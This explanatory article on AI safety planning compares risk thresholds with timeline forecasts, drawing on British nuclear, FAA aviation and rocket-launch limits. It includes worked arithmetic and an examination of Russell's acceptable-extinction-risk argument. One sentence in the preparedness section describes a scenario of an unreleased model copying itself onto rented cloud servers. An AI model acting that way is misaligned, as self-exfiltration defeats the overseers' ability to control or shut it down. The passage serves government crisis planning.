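# Acceptable Risk Thresholds and Timeline Forecasts in Safety Planning for Advanced AI

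## Two starting points for safety planning

Safety planning for advanced AI means choosing protections against harms that future AI systems could make possible, and building those protections in time. Some protections are built into a model, as when its developer trains it to refuse certain requests. Others are laws, inspections or emergency services. Companies and governments share the work, and both have to plan for systems that don't exist yet. They can start by deciding how much risk to tolerate, or by forecasting when the systems will arrive.

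Take a government that is drawing up its budget. Its scientific advisers warn that a future AI model could lead a person with no laboratory training through every step of making a dangerous virus. Suppose that no existing model can do this. The advisers suggest two safeguards. AI developers would have to verify who is asking before a model answers advanced questions in biology, and companies that sell synthetic DNA would have to screen every order for dangerous sequences. Both safeguards cost money, and both burden people who mean no harm. The cabinet wants to know how much to spend and how soon, and two officials each write a memo in reply. (The figures in the memos are invented.)

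### Beginning from a tolerable level of risk

The first official starts by asking how high a chance of disaster is acceptable, as she could for a dam or a chemical plant. She proposes that the yearly chance of an AI-assisted attack that kills a thousand people or more should be no higher than 1 in 10,000. Her analysts estimate that the new capability would bring the chance to 1 in 500 without safeguards, so the safeguards have to make such an attack twenty times less likely. The analysts think that identity checks would make it four times less likely, and that order screening would make it a further five times less likely. Together the two would just meet the limit, so she asks for both and for whatever budget they need. If they had fallen short, she would have asked for a third safeguard or a ban on releasing the model.

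She uses *risk* to mean the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) uses the same definition, taken from an international safety standard. Under this definition, a fault that makes a chatbot misquote train times every day can be a smaller risk than one that might, once in a century, help somebody start an epidemic. Safety planners apply the word only to harm, but managers sometimes use it more broadly. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that the general standard for organisations defines risk as any effect of uncertainty on their objectives, including welcome effects.

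Her figure of 1 in 10,000 is a *risk threshold*, a limit set in advance on the likelihood and severity of harm that an organisation will accept. Aviation and nuclear regulators have long used such limits. For AI, Koessler and colleagues sketch a threshold that caps the increase, in percentage points, in the likelihood that cybercriminals will use a system to cause a given amount of economic damage. A threshold has to be worded exactly enough to apply. According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), several evaluators with the same resources should agree on whether a model has crossed it. "No serious damage" would fail that test because each evaluator would have their own idea of what is serious.

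The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which offers developers a way to comply with the EU's AI Act, follows the same order as the first official. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers set their criteria for acceptable risk in advance, compare their risk estimates with those criteria, and are supposed to release a model only if every large-scale risk is acceptable. They choose the level themselves but cannot loosen it when a release is near. The Code bases its risk tiers on what a model can do, which is a common shortcut. A *capability threshold* is the level of ability at which a model needs further safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues say such thresholds use capability as a proxy for risk, and Koessler and colleagues add that a model's capabilities are easier to evaluate than its risk.

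### Beginning from a date

The second official wants to know when the virus-making model will exist. Forecasters give him a 10% chance that it arrives within two years, 50% within five and 90% within fifteen. He then asks how long each safeguard would take. Identity checks need about a year. Order screening needs a law, an inspectorate and new software, which would take four years in total. If work on screening starts now, it will more likely than not be running before the model appears, but if work starts in two years, it will probably be too late. He therefore asks for money for screening this year and for identity checks to begin at once, because they could be ready even if the model arrives early. He drops a third idea, a vaccine plant that would take twelve years to build, because the model would probably arrive first.

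The three percentages the forecasters gave him are a rough *timeline forecast*, a probability distribution over the date at which a stated level of AI arrives. People often reduce such a distribution to a single year, which loses much of the information in it. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord describes a forecaster whose median estimate is four years away but who leaves a 10% chance that the wait will exceed twenty-five years. Ord thinks almost everyone who hears "four years" will take it to mean between three and five.

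A forecast must also specify the level of AI it predicts. The best-known forecasts concern *general AI* (often called AGI, for artificial general intelligence), meaning AI that matches people across most cognitive work. A program that beats every human at chess falls well short of this, but one that could do the desk work of an accountant, a translator and an engineer about as well as they do would come close. Definitions differ in what they measure. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) compares an AI with the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt et al., 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, defines general AI by its ability to perform most economically valuable work at or above human level.

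*Transformative AI* means AI capable enough to change civilisation, so it is defined by its effects on the world. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reprints a 2016 definition by the philanthropic grant-maker Holden Karnofsky, who suggested that it would bring a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Ord's more concrete examples are AI that doubles the global rate of technological progress and AI that leaves half of all people permanently unemployable.

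General and transformative AI need not arrive together. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when it spreads into products and when it measurably changes society. A computer scientist who expects general AI within a few years and an economist who expects no large effect on jobs for decades could therefore both be right. A dangerous capability could also arrive before general AI. A model could be expert in virology and poor at much else, which is why the second official asked his forecasters about the virus rather than general intelligence.

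His other figures are *lead times*. A safeguard's lead time is the time needed to build it, put it in place and get it working. Ord estimates that a book meant to influence events takes about five years, from the first plan, through the contract, writing and printing, to when enough people have read it. Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, similarly observes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Congress can take several years to pass legislation, and that AI can change beyond recognition in that time.

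Lead times matter most for *preparedness*, which means having the people, plans, legal powers and equipment for an emergency ready before it begins. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which an unreleased model copies itself onto rented cloud computers. A prepared government would already know who would detect this, which agency would take charge and what law would let it order the machines shut down. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* makes the general point that people have to develop the tools and plans for a crisis long before it comes.

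Governments also plan as the second official does. The US defence act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. According to *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, the committee must assess where AI is heading, analyse the risks and what adversaries are doing, develop policies for adopting AI, and report to Congress by 31 January 2027. The legal-affairs publication Lawfare describes the committee as a body of senior officials who are to forecast AI development and plan for advanced systems such as AGI.

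### A judgment of value and an estimate of fact

The two memos open with different kinds of statement. The first official proposes 1 in 10,000 as the risk the country should be willing to bear, a judgment that no observation could prove wrong. A critic can call the figure too lax, too costly or unfair to the people most exposed, but these objections are also value judgments. Koessler and colleagues name three trade-offs behind any such figure: how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safeguards should count, and how cautious to be when all the estimates are uncertain. They call these trade-offs normative and regard regulators as the most legitimate people to settle them.

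When the forecasters say that there is a 50% chance within five years, they are estimating something that events will decide. In five years anyone can check whether the model exists. (One outcome cannot refute a 50% forecast, but a long run of outcomes can show that a forecaster's percentages are badly off.)

If safeguards turn out to be expensive, an official may argue in good faith for tolerating somewhat more risk, because cost is one of the things a society weighs. But a forecaster who pushes back the arrival date for that reason has made an error.

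Ord has an example that separates the two starting points well, though he uses it for another purpose. A mayor learns that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year. Ord criticizes a mayor who carries on as usual because the experts also find it credible that nothing will happen. But even a mayor who takes the 20% seriously still has to decide whether that is enough to evacuate. Most mayors would evacuate at 20% and hardly any would at one in a billion, so there is a limit somewhere in between, but geology can't determine where it should be.

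People can therefore agree on a forecast but not on how much risk to accept, or the reverse. Sarma and colleagues note that two decision-makers, such as a government official and a venture capitalist, may draw different conclusions from identical forecasts because they weigh security risks against the benefits of innovation differently. Conversely, two ministers who accept the limit of 1 in 10,000 will disagree about this year's budget if one expects the virus-making model next spring and the other expects it in twenty years.

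Readers cannot tell from a number's form whether it expresses a value or an estimate. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) presents a scenario in which governments delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, from 2030 to 2040. The later date is a recommendation, and the earlier one is a supposition about what would happen without the delay. The two memos also mix values and estimates. The first official's limit is a value, but her 1 in 500 and her figures for how well the safeguards work are estimates of fact. The second official's percentages are estimates, but he was content for screening to be ready "more likely than not", and that standard was a value judgement that did not come from the forecast.

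### Why the two approaches compete

If thresholds and forecasts are used to answer different questions, a planner might ask for both, as the EU's Code does. According to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*, developers have to describe their criteria for acceptable risk and estimate when their models might exceed the highest risk tier. The cabinet, however, has only one budget and one schedule, and the two officials claim to have settled the same three practical matters in different ways.

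One difference is what triggers action. The first official acts when the estimated risk is above the limit, whether the danger is two years away or twelve, while the second acts once the time remaining is no longer than the time needed for a safeguard. A rule about dates can decide whether a danger gets any attention at all. Mengesha and colleagues report that the UK's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years ahead, and also those below a set likelihood. A virus-making model that officials expected in three years would be left out under the first rule, however many people it might kill.

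They also disagree about urgency. One danger might be twenty times the tolerable level but fifteen years away, while another is only slightly above that level but will arrive next year. If the safeguards against each take a year to build, the first official assigns her best people to the distant danger and the second assigns his to the near one.

The officials also differ on how much is enough. The first stops spending when the remaining risk is below the limit, and not before, whatever the date. The second considers a programme adequate if it contains the most useful safeguards that can be working in time. Suppose the forecasters push every date back by fifteen years. In his memo, the vaccine plant becomes possible again and screening can wait for next year's budget, but none of the figures in her memo have to change. Suppose instead that parliament decides to accept ten times as much risk,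 1 in 1,000. She can then drop order screening, because identity checks alone reduce the chance to 1 in 2,000, while his schedule stays the same.

### The two arguments

Stripped of the example, the case for starting from tolerable risk runs as follows.

1. The purpose of safeguards is to keep the harm that AI may cause within what a society is willing to bear.
2. A society can state that limit in advance, as a likelihood and severity of harm.
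3. Analysts can estimate, well enough to guide decisions, how much risk an AI capability brings and how much of it each safeguard removes.
4. Safeguards that keep the risk below the limit are enough, and safeguards that leave it above the limit are too little, whenever the capability arrives.
5. Planners should therefore set the limit first, work out from it which safeguards to require, and hold back any capability whose safeguards are not ready.

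The case for starting from a forecast has a different first premise.

1. A safeguard prevents harm only if it is working when the danger arrives.
2. Many safeguards take years to build, and nobody can shorten all of those years by spending more.
3. Forecasters can estimate, well enough to guide decisions, when AI will reach a stated level.
4. That level is a fair guide to when the serious dangers begin.
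5. Developers will not wait for safeguards that are late, so a safeguard with a lead time longer than the time remaining is a poor use of money, however much risk it would remove.
6. Planners should therefore estimate the date first, choose the safeguards that can be ready by then, and start each one early enough to finish.

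## How safety requirements are derived from a risk threshold

The first official derived a list of safeguards from a limit of 1 in 10,000 with a few lines of arithmetic. Regulators of aircraft, nuclear plants and rockets have made similar calculations for decades and recorded where the numbers came from. Koessler and colleagues drew on these industries to develop a procedure for AI.

### What a threshold has to specify

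A complete AI risk threshold could require, for example, that releasing a model add no more than 0.001 a year to the expected number of biological attacks worldwide that kill at least a hundred people and would have failed without the model (the figures are invented). That limit is equivalent to an average of one such attack every thousand years.

That wording specifies a type of harm (deaths from biological attacks), a severity (a hundred or more), a probability, a period, a place and a kind of causation. If a regulator changes anything other than the probability, the same probability becomes stricter or laxer. As Koessler and colleagues point out, a limit that covers fewer kinds of accident should be lower, because it covers a smaller part of the total risk. The same holds for a shorter period. Aviation regulators state risk per flight-hour and nuclear regulators per reactor-year, so their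 figures need converting before comparison. An aircraft that flies 3,000 hours a year at a risk of 1 in a billion per hour has an annual risk of about 3 in a million.

For AI, a period of twelve months would fit the way companies plan. But a group that used a model to develop a biological weapon might need several years, and its attack would then not be counted. A threshold can also limit the area in which harm is counted. The US nuclear regulator considers the risk to individuals within one mile of a plant and the risk to the population within fifty miles. AI companies serve customers all over the world, so an AI threshold may need no geographic boundary.

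Causation is harder to define. Lawyers use the "but-for" test, under which something causes a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. A general-purpose model contributes a little to so many events that this test alone would count far too many harms. Koessler and colleagues suggest counting only direct effects, so an attack by someone who used the model would count, but the lost wages of workers displaced by AI would not. They admit that direct and indirect effects can be hard to tell apart.

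The example limits *marginal risk*, the risk that an AI system adds to a stated baseline. This suits dangers that already exist, such as cyberattacks. If AI creates a wholly new danger, the baseline risk is zero. The increase has to be measured in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths. The choice of baseline is less clear. It could be a world without AI, or the present world with every competitor's model already in it, and the two can give very different estimates of marginal risk once several companies sell similar models.

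Two other kinds of threshold are less directly tied to harm. A compute threshold is based on the amount of computation used to train a model. The EU's AI Act puts stricter duties on developers whose models took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train. Developers can easily measure training compute and predict it before training starts, but it is a poor guide to danger, and Koessler and colleagues would use it only to pick out models for closer review. A capability threshold is more closely tied to harm, but it still leaves out how many people want to misuse the capability and how well society could respond. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) treats a capability score as one input to an estimate of risk. The estimate itself has to be in units of harm and likelihood, which only a risk threshold uses.

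### Risk to one person and risk to many

Regulators often set separate limits for *individual risk*, the chance that a particular person dies, and *societal risk*, the chance that one event kills many people. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) normally assesses individual risk for a hypothetical member of the public with the greatest exposure, perhaps someone living on the site boundary. According to ONR's *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024), its measure of societal risk covers accidents that could cause 100 or more deaths, immediately or eventually.

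A single limit can't cover both each person's risk and the risk of many people dying at once. Suppose a million people each run a 1 in a million chance of dying in a given year because of some industry. The industry might kill about one of them every year, or it might kill all of them together once in a million years on average. Each person's risk is the same in both cases, but a government would prepare for them very differently.

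To deal with this, regulators draw a graph with the number of deaths, N, along the bottom and the yearly frequency, F, of accidents that kill N or more people up the side. Both scales go up in tenfold steps. The threshold is a line that slopes downwards. For example, regulators might allow accidents that kill ten or more people once in 1,000 years, a hundred or more once in 10,000 years, and a thousand or more once in 100,000 years. On this line, an accident ten times as deadly has to be ten times as rare. A regulator who thinks that one disaster with a thousand deaths is worse than a thousand separate deaths would draw a steeper line. Analysts then plot the plant's estimated curve on the graph, and the plant fails if its curve rises above the line at any point.

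Many regulators limit the risk to an individual to 1 in a million per year, but their limits for large accidents differ widely. In a survey that Koessler and colleagues cite, the acceptable frequency of an accident that kills a thousand people ranged from 1 in a million per year, for transporting dangerous substances in Britain, to 1 in 100 billion per year, for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland.

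### The British nuclear limits

A single limit also doesn't settle whether the owner of a plant whose risk is just below it must make the plant much safer when that would cost very little. Britain addresses this with two limits and a duty that applies between them.

This approach grew out of the public inquiry into Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in Suffolk. In 1986 the inspector, Sir Frank Layfield, recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national safety regulator, publish guidelines on how much risk to workers and the public was tolerable. HSE (1988) did so in a document on nuclear power stations, which it revised in 1992. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* later extended the approach beyond the nuclear industry.

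The two limits create three regions, which HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* sets out for sites that handle dangerous chemicals. Risk above the upper limit is unacceptable, and risk below the lower limit is broadly acceptable. Risk between the limits is tolerable only if it is *as low as reasonably practicable* (ALARP). Koessler and colleagues give the upper limit for a member of the public near a nuclear plant as a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year, and the lower limit as 1 in a million.

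These two figures come from comparisons with other risks, not from a more basic principle. The reasoning was that a plant should not expose its neighbours to more danger than they evidently tolerate elsewhere. ONR describes its accident targets as reference levels, not legal limits, and traces them to arguments at public inquiries and government statements about the relative risks of different activities. HSE also looked at the risks people run in ordinary life, such as driving.

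In the middle region, a legal duty determines how far a risk must be reduced. Since 1974, British employers have had to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable". Under the courts' interpretation, an employer may stop only when the money, time and trouble of reducing the risk further would be grossly disproportionate to the risk. ONR has no formula for "grossly", but for high risks it starts from a factor of ten, which came from evidence at the Sizewell B inquiry. On that starting point, if a new filter would prevent £2 million worth of expected harm, the owner of a high-risk plant would have to install it unless it cost more than about £20 million.

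So the owner can't use cost to justify a risk above the upper limit, but once the risk is below it, cost determines how much further the owner must reduce it. This is a sensible way to keep owners from treating the limit as a target. But it requires a lot of judgment, and critics cited by Koessler and colleagues say ALARP is vague, causes excessive caution and holds back innovation. American reactor regulation relies more on fixed numbers. *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* (Behrens and Özcan) reports that US operators must show that the chance of core damage is below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year and the chance of a large release of radiation is below 1 in a million. British inspectors, by contrast, judge each site's case individually. The consultation draft of ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026) tells them to put the overall balance of safety ahead of rigid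 compliance with each principle.

### How aviation arrived at one in a billion

Each catastrophic failure condition in an airliner should have an average probability of no more than about 1 in a billion per flight-hour. A *failure condition* is a state that one or more faults can put an aircraft into, such as the loss of all power to the flight controls. It is catastrophic if it would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft.

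The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) explains the origin of the number in an appendix to its guidance for manufacturers, *System Design and Analysis* (2024). The reasoning dates from the certification of Concorde, the supersonic airliner. In the 1960s the British regulator estimated that the chance of a severe accident was about 1 in a million per flight-hour, and that about a tenth of those accidents came from faults in aircraft systems. All such faults together should therefore cause a severe accident less than once in 10 million flight-hours.

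To check this, engineers would have had to analyse every hazard on the aircraft and add up the probabilities, which the regulator found onerous and somewhat impractical. It assumed instead that an aircraft has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions, and gave each an equal share of the total:

1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000

The three factors were justified in very different ways. The first was an estimate of how often severe accidents happened. It became a standard only because the regulator, in effect, accepted that faults on a new aircraft might cause accidents about as often as they already did. The second was a rough guess about causes. The third was chosen for convenience and can be wrong. An aircraft with three hundred catastrophic failure conditions, each exactly at its limit, would have three times the total risk allowed.

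The FAA sets looser limits for less serious failures, which gives aviation its own version of the sloping line.

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight-hour (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Some discomfort, slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
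| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

A hypothetical example shows how such a limit becomes a design requirement. Suppose that an aircraft's flight controls need electrical power, and that a power supply fails about once in 50,000 hours. One supply is far too unreliable to meet the limit. If the aircraft has two and they fail independently, the chance of losing both in the same hour is 1 in 2.5 billion, which meets the limit. The designers therefore fit two supplies, and they have to keep them apart because the calculation doesn't hold if a fire or fluid leak can disable both at once. The FAA expects manufacturers to look for such common causes, including maintenance errors that affect both systems.

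As a rule, the FAA also requires that no single fault can lead to a catastrophe, however unlikely the fault is. Nor does it accept a calculation that meets the limit if experience shows that the failure can happen. The FAA says that its figures are not goals for the accident rate. It has kept them since Concorde because aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe in service, which is a better reason to trust the figures than the original calculations.

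### How three limits for rocket launches became one

The FAA also licenses commercial rocket launches. It used to set separate limits on the risk to the public from falling debris, toxic releases and blast waves from explosions. Each limit was 0.00003 expected casualties per launch. Analysts calculate expected casualties by multiplying the casualties in each possible accident by its probability and adding the results. The FAA's *Changing the Collective Risk Limits for Launches and Reentries* (2016) replaced the three limits with a single limit of 0.0001 for all three dangers combined.

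The total allowed risk barely changed, from 90 in a million (three limits of 30) to 100 in a million (1 in 10,000). But operators could now use the whole allowance on one danger. A launch with 60 in a million from debris and nothing from the other two would have broken the old rule, but it satisfies the new one. The old rule was a problem for SpaceX when it wanted to fly the first stage of a Falcon 9 rocket back to Cape Canaveral. According to the FAA's *Waiver of Acceptable Risk Restriction for Launch*, clearing the site of visitors, journalists and non-essential staff would cut the expected casualties to as few as 86 in a million. That was within the US Air Force's combined limit of 100 in a million, but almost all of it came from debris, so it exceeded the old limit of 30 in a million for a single danger. Here, too, a risk limit led to a specific safeguard, in this case clearing the site.

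The FAA also stated the limit to one significant figure, so a calculated risk of up to 149 in a million rounds down to 1 in 10,000. ACTA, a firm that analyses launch risks, objected that this raised the limit to 50% above Air Force and NASA practice. The agency replied that the calculations were too uncertain to distinguish 100 in a million from 149 in a million. For one Falcon 9 flight, two equally acceptable methods had given probabilities of failure that differed by about 40%. The agency's point about measurement is fair, but it doesn't quite answer ACTA's objection, because the agency could have allowed for the uncertainty by rounding up.

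The FAA relied on precedent to set the level. The Air Force had conducted more than 5,000 launches under the older limit of 30 in a million before it concluded in 2010 that 100 in a million for all three dangers would not harm public safety. NASA adopted the same figure that year. By law the FAA may regulate launches only as far as public safety requires, and it saw no evidence for being stricter than the Air Force and NASA. The rocket company Blue Origin asked for a limit ten times looser because government launch sites had sometimes waived their rules up to that level. The FAA refused, arguing that an ordinary limit should be stricter than what people may accept in unusual circumstances.

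A 1 in 10,000 chance of one casualty and a 1 in a million chance of a hundred both come to 0.0001 expected casualties, so a limit on the expected number treats them the same. The current US rule, eCFR's *§ 450.101 Safety criteria*, therefore keeps the collective limit but adds other requirements. No member of the public may face more than a 1 in a million chance of becoming a casualty in any one launch, and operators must take separate precautions against accidents that could hurt many people, for example by fitting a system that aborts the flight.

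### A procedure for AI

For AI, Koessler and colleagues propose to work from the threshold to the safeguards in four steps.

1. Set a risk threshold.
2. Build a *risk model*, a map of the steps from a model's abilities to a harm, with a probability for each step where analysts can give one.
3. Use the risk model to find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the threshold if nobody added safeguards. This becomes the capability threshold.
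4. Choose safeguards that would bring the risk back below the threshold, and require them for every model that reaches that level.

The second step takes the most work. A risk model for a biological attack might cover the first idea, acquiring an agent, growing it in quantity, preparing it for use and releasing it. AI could help with some of these stages but not others. Touzet and colleagues stress that analysts need both scenarios and probability estimates, because without scenarios they tend to estimate whatever is easy to measure, and they can't compare dangers without estimates. Koessler and colleagues think a complete risk model of a general-purpose technology isn't yet possible, and would begin with a few important scenarios. For the third step, they would also draw on near misses, small-scale harms and trends.

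In 2024, AI companies were already setting capability thresholds, but they mostly asked whether an ability could lead to large-scale harm and seldom how likely that harm was. Leaving out likelihood can make a threshold too strict, because attackers may have no access to the model or society may have strengthened its defences in the meantime.

The four steps use the risk threshold *indirectly*. The threshold helps to set a standing rule, and a company about to release a model only has to test what the model can do. US nuclear regulators similarly consult their safety goals when deciding whether plants need new requirements. Most industries use thresholds *directly*. They estimate an activity's risk, compare it with the limit, and, if it is too high, add safeguards and estimate again. For example, EDF Energy's *Review of PSA results* compares the calculated risks of a reactor design for Britain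 with the regulator's numerical targets. Koessler and colleagues would rely mainly on indirect use for AI, because tests of capabilities are much more dependable than estimates of risk. They would keep direct use as a check, in case a capability threshold is misplaced or out of date.

In both uses, the risk threshold is meant to inform decisions without determining them, because estimates of AI risk are still unreliable. If a model exceeded the threshold, for example, the company might have to run further tests or notify its board or a regulator, who could have the power to stop the release. A company might also learn that one of its capability thresholds allows too much risk but keep it anyway, because the capability brings large benefits or because there are good reasons to distrust the estimate.

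Aviation regulators also don't rely on the number alone, but this mostly makes their requirements stricter. A manufacturer whose calculation meets the threshold of 1 in a billion may still have to do more, whereas under the AI proposal a company whose estimate exceeds the threshold may still be able to go ahead. That flexibility is reasonable while the estimates are poor, but it leaves a good deal to the company's own judgment.

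### The case for having a threshold at all

According to Koessler and colleagues, the main reason to use a risk threshold alongside capability thresholds is that it directly concerns the harm the public cares about. A capability threshold can be set in the wrong place, or can single out an ability that turns out to be harmless, and only an estimate of harm would reveal the mistake.

Measuring risks in a common unit also lets a company compare them. If it sets separate capability thresholds for hacking and biology by intuition, it may unknowingly tolerate a hundred times more risk from one than from the other. If it estimates expected deaths for both, it can move money and staff to where they prevent more harm. The paper concedes that a company could do this with the estimates alone, without setting a risk threshold.

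A risk threshold makes it harder to ignore a risk estimate, because someone has to compare the two and act on the result. It also makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that the estimated risk was acceptable, which is tempting once a product is finished. However, the company may then be tempted to adjust its assumptions until the estimate is low enough. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that companies ask different experts about different steps of an attack, so that no single expert controls the result.

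Their last argument is that risk thresholds are more flexible. AI changes quickly, so a law that requires a particular safeguard may soon require the wrong one, whereas a risk threshold leaves developers free to find cheaper or better protection. But regulators then need the expertise to judge whether a developer's risk estimate is sound, and may have to produce their own.

Some critics object that AI is like electricity, with so many uses that no developer could foresee or answer for all the consequences. Proponents of a threshold reply that the law already deals with this problem by not holding people liable for everything they help to cause, and that a regulator can do the same by specifying which effects count. They think a threshold is most justified where a single event could do great harm and where no other company stands between the developer and the user.

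### A worked example

This example applies the whole procedure to the earlier threshold of 0.001 additional successful attacks a year. All the figures are illustrative. Suppose that groups around the world attempt such an attack once every two years (0.5 times a year), and that 1% of attempts succeed without help from AI. A new model without safeguards would raise this success rate to 5%.

| | Calculation | Successful attacks per year |
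|---|---|---|
| Without the model | 0.5 × 1% | 0.005 |
| With the unguarded model | 0.5 × 5% | 0.025 |
| Increase | 0.025 − 0.005 | 0.02 |
| Increase allowed | set in advance | 0.001 |

The increase is twenty times the limit. Safeguards have to remove 0.019 of the 0.02, which is 95%.

The same figures give the capability threshold. With 0.5 attempts a year, an increase of 0.001 corresponds to a rise of 0.2 percentage points in the success rate. If the rate is now 1%, a model could go on sale without safeguards as long as it would not raise the rate above 1.2%. Testers would then have the difficult task of working out which laboratory results correspond to a 1.2% success rate in the real world.

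The next step is to choose safeguards. Suppose that training the model to refuse dangerous requests removes 80% of the increase, and that identity checks remove 75% of what is left. Together they leave 5% of the increase, which just meets the requirement. This calculation holds only if the two safeguards fail independently, like the power supplies on the aircraft. If everyone who can get round the refusals can also get past the identity checks, the checks add nothing, and the remaining increase is 0.004 a year, four times the limit.

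The safeguards required also depend on the number of attempts. If news of the model encouraged more people to try, and attempts doubled to one a year, the unguarded model would lead to 0.05 successes a year. That is 0.045 more than before, and safeguards would have to remove nearly 98% of the increase. Unlike faulty valves, attackers respond to opportunities and defences. For this reason ONR, the British nuclear regulator, doesn't apply its numerical framework to security. It considers the threat from an "intelligent adversary" unsuited to numerical estimates and assesses it qualitatively. Setting a numerical limit for AI misuse departs from that practice.

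### Why developers cannot simply share out the limit

Now suppose that ten companies, rather than one, sell equally capable models, and that a regulator wants to keep the whole industry within 0.001 additional attacks a year. As in the Concorde calculation, it could give each company a tenth of that limit, or 0.0001. If attackers spread themselves evenly across the models, each model would be used in 0.05 attempts a year. Without safeguards, each would add 0.002 successful attacks a year, so each company would again need safeguards that remove 95% of the increase to stay within its share.

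If one company then drops its safeguards and attackers don't switch models, the total is nine times 0.0001 plus 0.002, or 0.0029 successes a year, about three times the limit. But attackers can switch. If they all move to the unguarded model, it is used in all 0.5 attempts and the total rises to 0.02 successes a year, the same as if none of the ten companies had safeguards. This is twenty times what the regulator allowed, even though the other nine companies are still within their shares.

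Dividing the limit works for an aircraft because making the electrical system more reliable doesn't make a hydraulic leak more likely. Attackers who are free to choose will use the model with the weakest protection, so the added risk depends on that model and not on the sum of ten separate risks. (In practice some attackers won't know which model that is, and the true figure would lie somewhere between 0.0029 and 0.02.) The regulator therefore needs to require that the safeguards on every model of this ability remove at least 95% of the increase, whatever the model's market share.

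The choice of baseline can undermine even that. Once the unguarded model is on sale, each of the other nine companies can argue that removing its own safeguards would add no risk, because attackers already have what they need. The argument is correct if the baseline is a world that contains the competitor's model. Koessler and colleagues warn of a similar problem, in which each company behaves recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to. A regulator can prevent this argument by measuring every model against a world without AI, and by requiring each company to show that the increase in risk would stay within 0.001 even if every attacker chose its model.

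## How much risk from advanced AI could be acceptable

The worked example began from an invented limit of 0.001 attacks a year. A real regulator would have to justify its limit. Regulators in other fields have based theirs on the risks people already take, on another industry's limits, or on a comparison of costs and benefits. For human extinction, the worst harm attributed to AI, these methods have produced acceptable risk levels ranging from 1 in 100 million a year to 97%.

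### Three ways to choose a number

One way to estimate acceptable risk is through *revealed preference*, which means inferring people's values from what they do. If a typical driver has a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying in a crash each year and goes on driving, an economist might infer that a technology with similar benefits could acceptably impose a similar risk. But a driver chooses the trip, gains from it and can slow down, whereas most people exposed to a dangerous AI model would have no say in its release. People also run risks that they have never heard of or can't afford to avoid, so running a risk isn't always the same as accepting it.

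A regulator who borrows a risk limit from another industry avoids much of the argument over where to set it, because someone has already held an inquiry and weighed the objections. But that limit reflects how useful the other industry's product is, how many people one accident can kill, and how well engineers can estimate the chance of an accident.

Cost-benefit analysis has no fixed level of acceptable risk. A risk is worth taking if people gain more from the activity than they can expect to lose, and if no safer way to get the same gain would cost less. The analyst needs a common unit for deaths and benefits, usually money or years of life, and much of the disagreement is about that unit.

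### Russell's argument from nuclear power

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, bases his limit on extinction risk on the one for nuclear meltdowns. In Damian Whitworth's interview *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), he said that if one in ten million a year is an acceptable chance of a meltdown, then the acceptable chance of extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* quotes his pre-trial testimony of 2 December 2025 for Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Russell said there that humanity would accept something closer to 1 in 100 million per year, and that the risk should be no worse than the background risk from asteroids.

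Written out in full, the argument is:

1. Society accepts a nuclear meltdown only if its chance is no more than about 1 in 10 million a year.
2. Human extinction would be far worse than a meltdown.
3. The worse an outcome is, the lower its acceptable chance.
4. The acceptable chance of extinction from AI is therefore 1 in 100 million a year or lower.
5. Leading developers and researchers put the actual chance at 10% or more.
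6. AI development as it stands is therefore far too dangerous to allow.

The meltdown figure is the weakest part of Russell's argument, and he has varied it. Koch's *Germansplaining* reports that Russell, in a Munich talk, put the accepted risk at one in a million a year. The American limit for core damage (a meltdown) is laxer than either figure, at 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. Applying Russell's tenfold step to that limit would give 1 in 100,000.

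Extinction is worse than a meltdown, but Russell doesn't derive the step of ten to a hundred from anything. One could derive it by extending the sloping line that regulators draw for large accidents. The example line given earlier allows an accident with a thousand deaths once in 100,000 years. Extinction would kill about 8 billion people, 8 million times as many, so the line would allow it once in 800 billion years. AI would then have to be 8,000 times safer than asteroids are on Russell's figure. No engineer could demonstrate that level of safety, so the limit would be of little use.

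The comparison with asteroids avoids this problem, since a species that already lives with a risk of 1 in 100 million loses little if the risk doubles. But nobody chose the asteroid risk, and space agencies pay to search for asteroids, which suggests that governments would like the risk to be lower and tolerate what they can't yet remove.

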